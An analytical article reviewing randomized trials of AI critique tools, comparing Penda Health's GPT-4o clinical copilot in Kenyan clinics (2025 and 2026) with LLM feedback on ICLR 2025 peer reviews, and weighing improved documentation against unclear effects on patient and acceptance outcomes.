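Penda randomly gave the new version of AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Some clinicians left before the rollout began, so the analysis covers 57 with the tool and 49 without. For those without it, AI Consult ran invisibly and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

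The published total of 39,849 visits seems to be a slip, since the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. The summary in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reaches the higher total by listing 20,859 visits with AI instead of 20,589.

A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results for the main period, which began on 1 March.

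| Type of error | Reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Errors were very common by the panel's standards, so the AI had plenty to correct.

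The doctors judged the notes without seeing the patients, so a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer looked the same as one who never asked. Notes also grew longer with the AI, reaching about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 without it. Some of the errors that the AI appeared to prevent may therefore have been omissions from the notes rather than mistakes in care. The reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%, when two OpenAI models rated the notes instead. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because clinicians were already writing for an AI reader.

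OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis and writing. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the results, but the interests still made an independent trial more valuable.

#### What happened when Penda coached clinicians

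In the first weeks, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Some alerts arrived too late to be useful, and OpenAI reports that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

Penda sped up the system and then began a campaign in which respected colleagues explained the tool, staff coached clinicians individually, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% after that, but this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 in a simple test).

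The main results therefore come from critique combined with pressure to act on it. That pressure could also have led clinicians to add a sentence to the notes to satisfy the AI's check, without changing the treatment.

The share of visits in which the AI's first response to any part of the notes was a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues interpret this drop as learning. The result is more encouraging than that of the four-week study of news items, in which people got no better at judging new items alone. However, the clinicians may have learned either to practise better medicine or just to write the notes that the AI looks for. Penda could test which by hiding the alerts from experienced users and having doctors observe their visits.

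The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without, a difference that adds up to more than an hour over 20 patients.

Patients did not clearly benefit. On follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better (p = 0.23), but only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

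### The 2026 trial: no clear effect on patients

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

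The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family doctors who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

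#### How the adjusted result can point the other way

Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI, and after adjustment they were 23% lower. This can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of clinics, as they did here because the researchers randomized clinicians, not patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's.

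The invented numbers below show how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall because it treated most of the sicker patients. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing clinicians within the same clinic removes the problem, which is roughly what the adjustment did.

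The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These were a tiny share of the patients, but the difference of 32 is large compared with about 100 failures in each group.

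The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, detecting the difference would take roughly 128,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a similar figure, saying that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000 patients.

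The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult until that week. If they learned anything lasting from it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

#### Better ratings and similar prescriptions

Expert reviewers rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. However, clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing.

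Specific decisions changed less. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group. Treatment of high blood pressure and use of malaria drugs did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. Across all patients, antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI. This saving exceeded the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

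### Why clinicians didn't follow good alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

In most of that 72%, clinicians had followed the alert at least in part. They ignored only 232 alerts completely, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses involved some follow-through. The panel seems to have expected clinicians to do more of what the AI recommended.

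Clinicians certainly rejected some correct AI output, which is called underreliance. They ignored 232 alerts, and only 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 150 of the ignored alerts met that standard. But an alert can be appropriate and still be a low priority in a short visit, and a clinician may know something that the notes don't mention. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained that the AI gave red alerts for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

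Neither study measured defensiveness, so it is hard to tell how many clinicians rejected alerts because they resented the criticism. All 36 users who answered the anonymous survey said the tool improved their care, but the 21 who did not answer may have been the most resistant. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the coaching period. Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest, though they might also have disliked having their performance ranked.

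Workload probably explains more. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds the AI's recommendations helpful about half the time. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, when an alert could do little good. In the 2025 study, clinicians received coaching, resolved more alerts and took over three minutes longer per visit. Clinicians in the trial had no extra incentive to use the tool, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may have measured time differently, but those in the trial don't seem to have spent much time on the alerts.

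Asking clinicians to choose a reason whenever they dismiss an alert would help distinguish between these explanations, as long as they didn't start clicking through the question without considering it.

Clinicians who ignore good advice from an AI may still accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) reports that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters it examined. The AI made harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the AI fully removed a risk in the original notes. If clinicians were mainly using their expertise to filter the advice, far fewer harmful recommendations should have reached the final notes. Like the students who accepted most of the flawed suggestions on their proposals, the clinicians may not have had time to examine each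 recommendation.

### AI feedback for peer reviewers

Peer reviewers are experts who volunteer to assess other researchers' papers, and authors often complain that the reviews they receive are vague. For ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built an AI that criticised the reviews (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). They randomly assigned each submitted paper to have none, half or all of its reviews eligible for feedback, which put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

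The AI's suggestions appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see them. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drafted a list of comments, and further copies merged the lists, removed mistakes and nitpicking, and formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked feedback that only praised the reviewer or repeated the review. Feedback went to 18,946 reviews, typically three or four suggestions each. Most of the other reviews in the feedback group were already good enough not to need any.

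The AI looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks in reviews. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare, because the AI had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that showed it. Most suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific. The AI was not supposed to add new criticisms of the paper, and it didn't see the reviewer's scores. It mostly challenged how reviewers had expressed their judgments, which is much milder than challenging the judgments themselves.

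#### Longer reviews and similar decisions

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's effect, because the first figure leaves out reviews that the AI considered good enough already. But even if nobody revised any review that didn't receive feedback, 22.4% of the whole feedback group would have revised, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. Reviewers used about 18% of all the suggestions.

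| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' responses to authors | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

To measure quality, two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. In the organisers' summary, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar describe this as the feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. But all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had revised and used more than 60% of the suggestions. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback did not revise at all. The comparison also left out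 revisions by the control group, which might also have been improvements.

Average scores did not change significantly more in the feedback group than in the control group, before or during the discussion with authors. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly either, and a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 percentage points lower to 3.3 percentage points higher with feedback. Zou and Thakkar say they would expect this, since the AI was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against a paper.

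#### How reviewers experienced the feedback

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. In the survey, 78% said they had intended to revise their review, but only 57% revised it. That is twice the rate in the trial, so the respondents were probably unusually interested in the feedback.

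On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, reviewers rated the feedback slightly relevant (4.51) but not constructive (3.88). They did not feel less responsible for their reviews. Those who revised mostly added explanations or made their wording clearer. One said the AI had helped extend a review from about 200 words to 250, but still didn't consider it very useful. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that reviewers see their main job as judging whether research is original and sound, and the AI mostly helped with the wording.

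Some reactions were defensive. One reviewer disliked the AI because "it's like a critic", refused to go back to a finished draft, and thought senior colleagues might be even less receptive. Other objections were about the content. The AI missed the actions one reviewer had already suggested for the authors and recommended less useful ones. Several reviewers found the advice too general. One who hadn't revised blamed laziness.

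More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews (ρ = −0.30, p = 0.037). They may have been more defensive, or their reviews may have needed less work. The evidence is weak, because Chen and colleagues tested several background characteristics and only experience was significantly linked to revising.

### Better documents without clearly better outcomes

In both settings, AI critique improved what professionals wrote, but neither trial established that it improved outcomes. Part of the reason is that the documents affect outcomes only indirectly. At ICLR, the feedback led at most about one in six reviewers to make a revision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Each paper had about four reviewers, and their scores barely changed. In Kenya, the 2025 panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure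 within two weeks. Most of the errors that doctors can find in the notes therefore don't cause a failure in that time, and most of the errors that an AI prevents wouldn't have caused one either.

The quality ratings may also overstate the improvement, because both tools asked for more detail and the people grading the results valued detail. A more detailed note can help the next clinician without changing the diagnosis, and a more specific review can help an author without changing the review's score.

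Real improvements may not show up in the outcomes, however. ICLR accepts about a third of papers, and could keep doing so even if better reviews helped it choose the right ones. A better test would be to send the same papers to two separate committees. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. If feedback makes reviewers' judgments more reliable, committees that receive it should disagree less often.

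The Kenyan trial's measure could fail to capture even a large benefit from the AI. If Njeri had diagnosed a cold and sent the baby with the heart murmur home, his fever would probably have passed within a few days. The trial would then have counted his treatment as a success unless someone else found the heart defect within two weeks.
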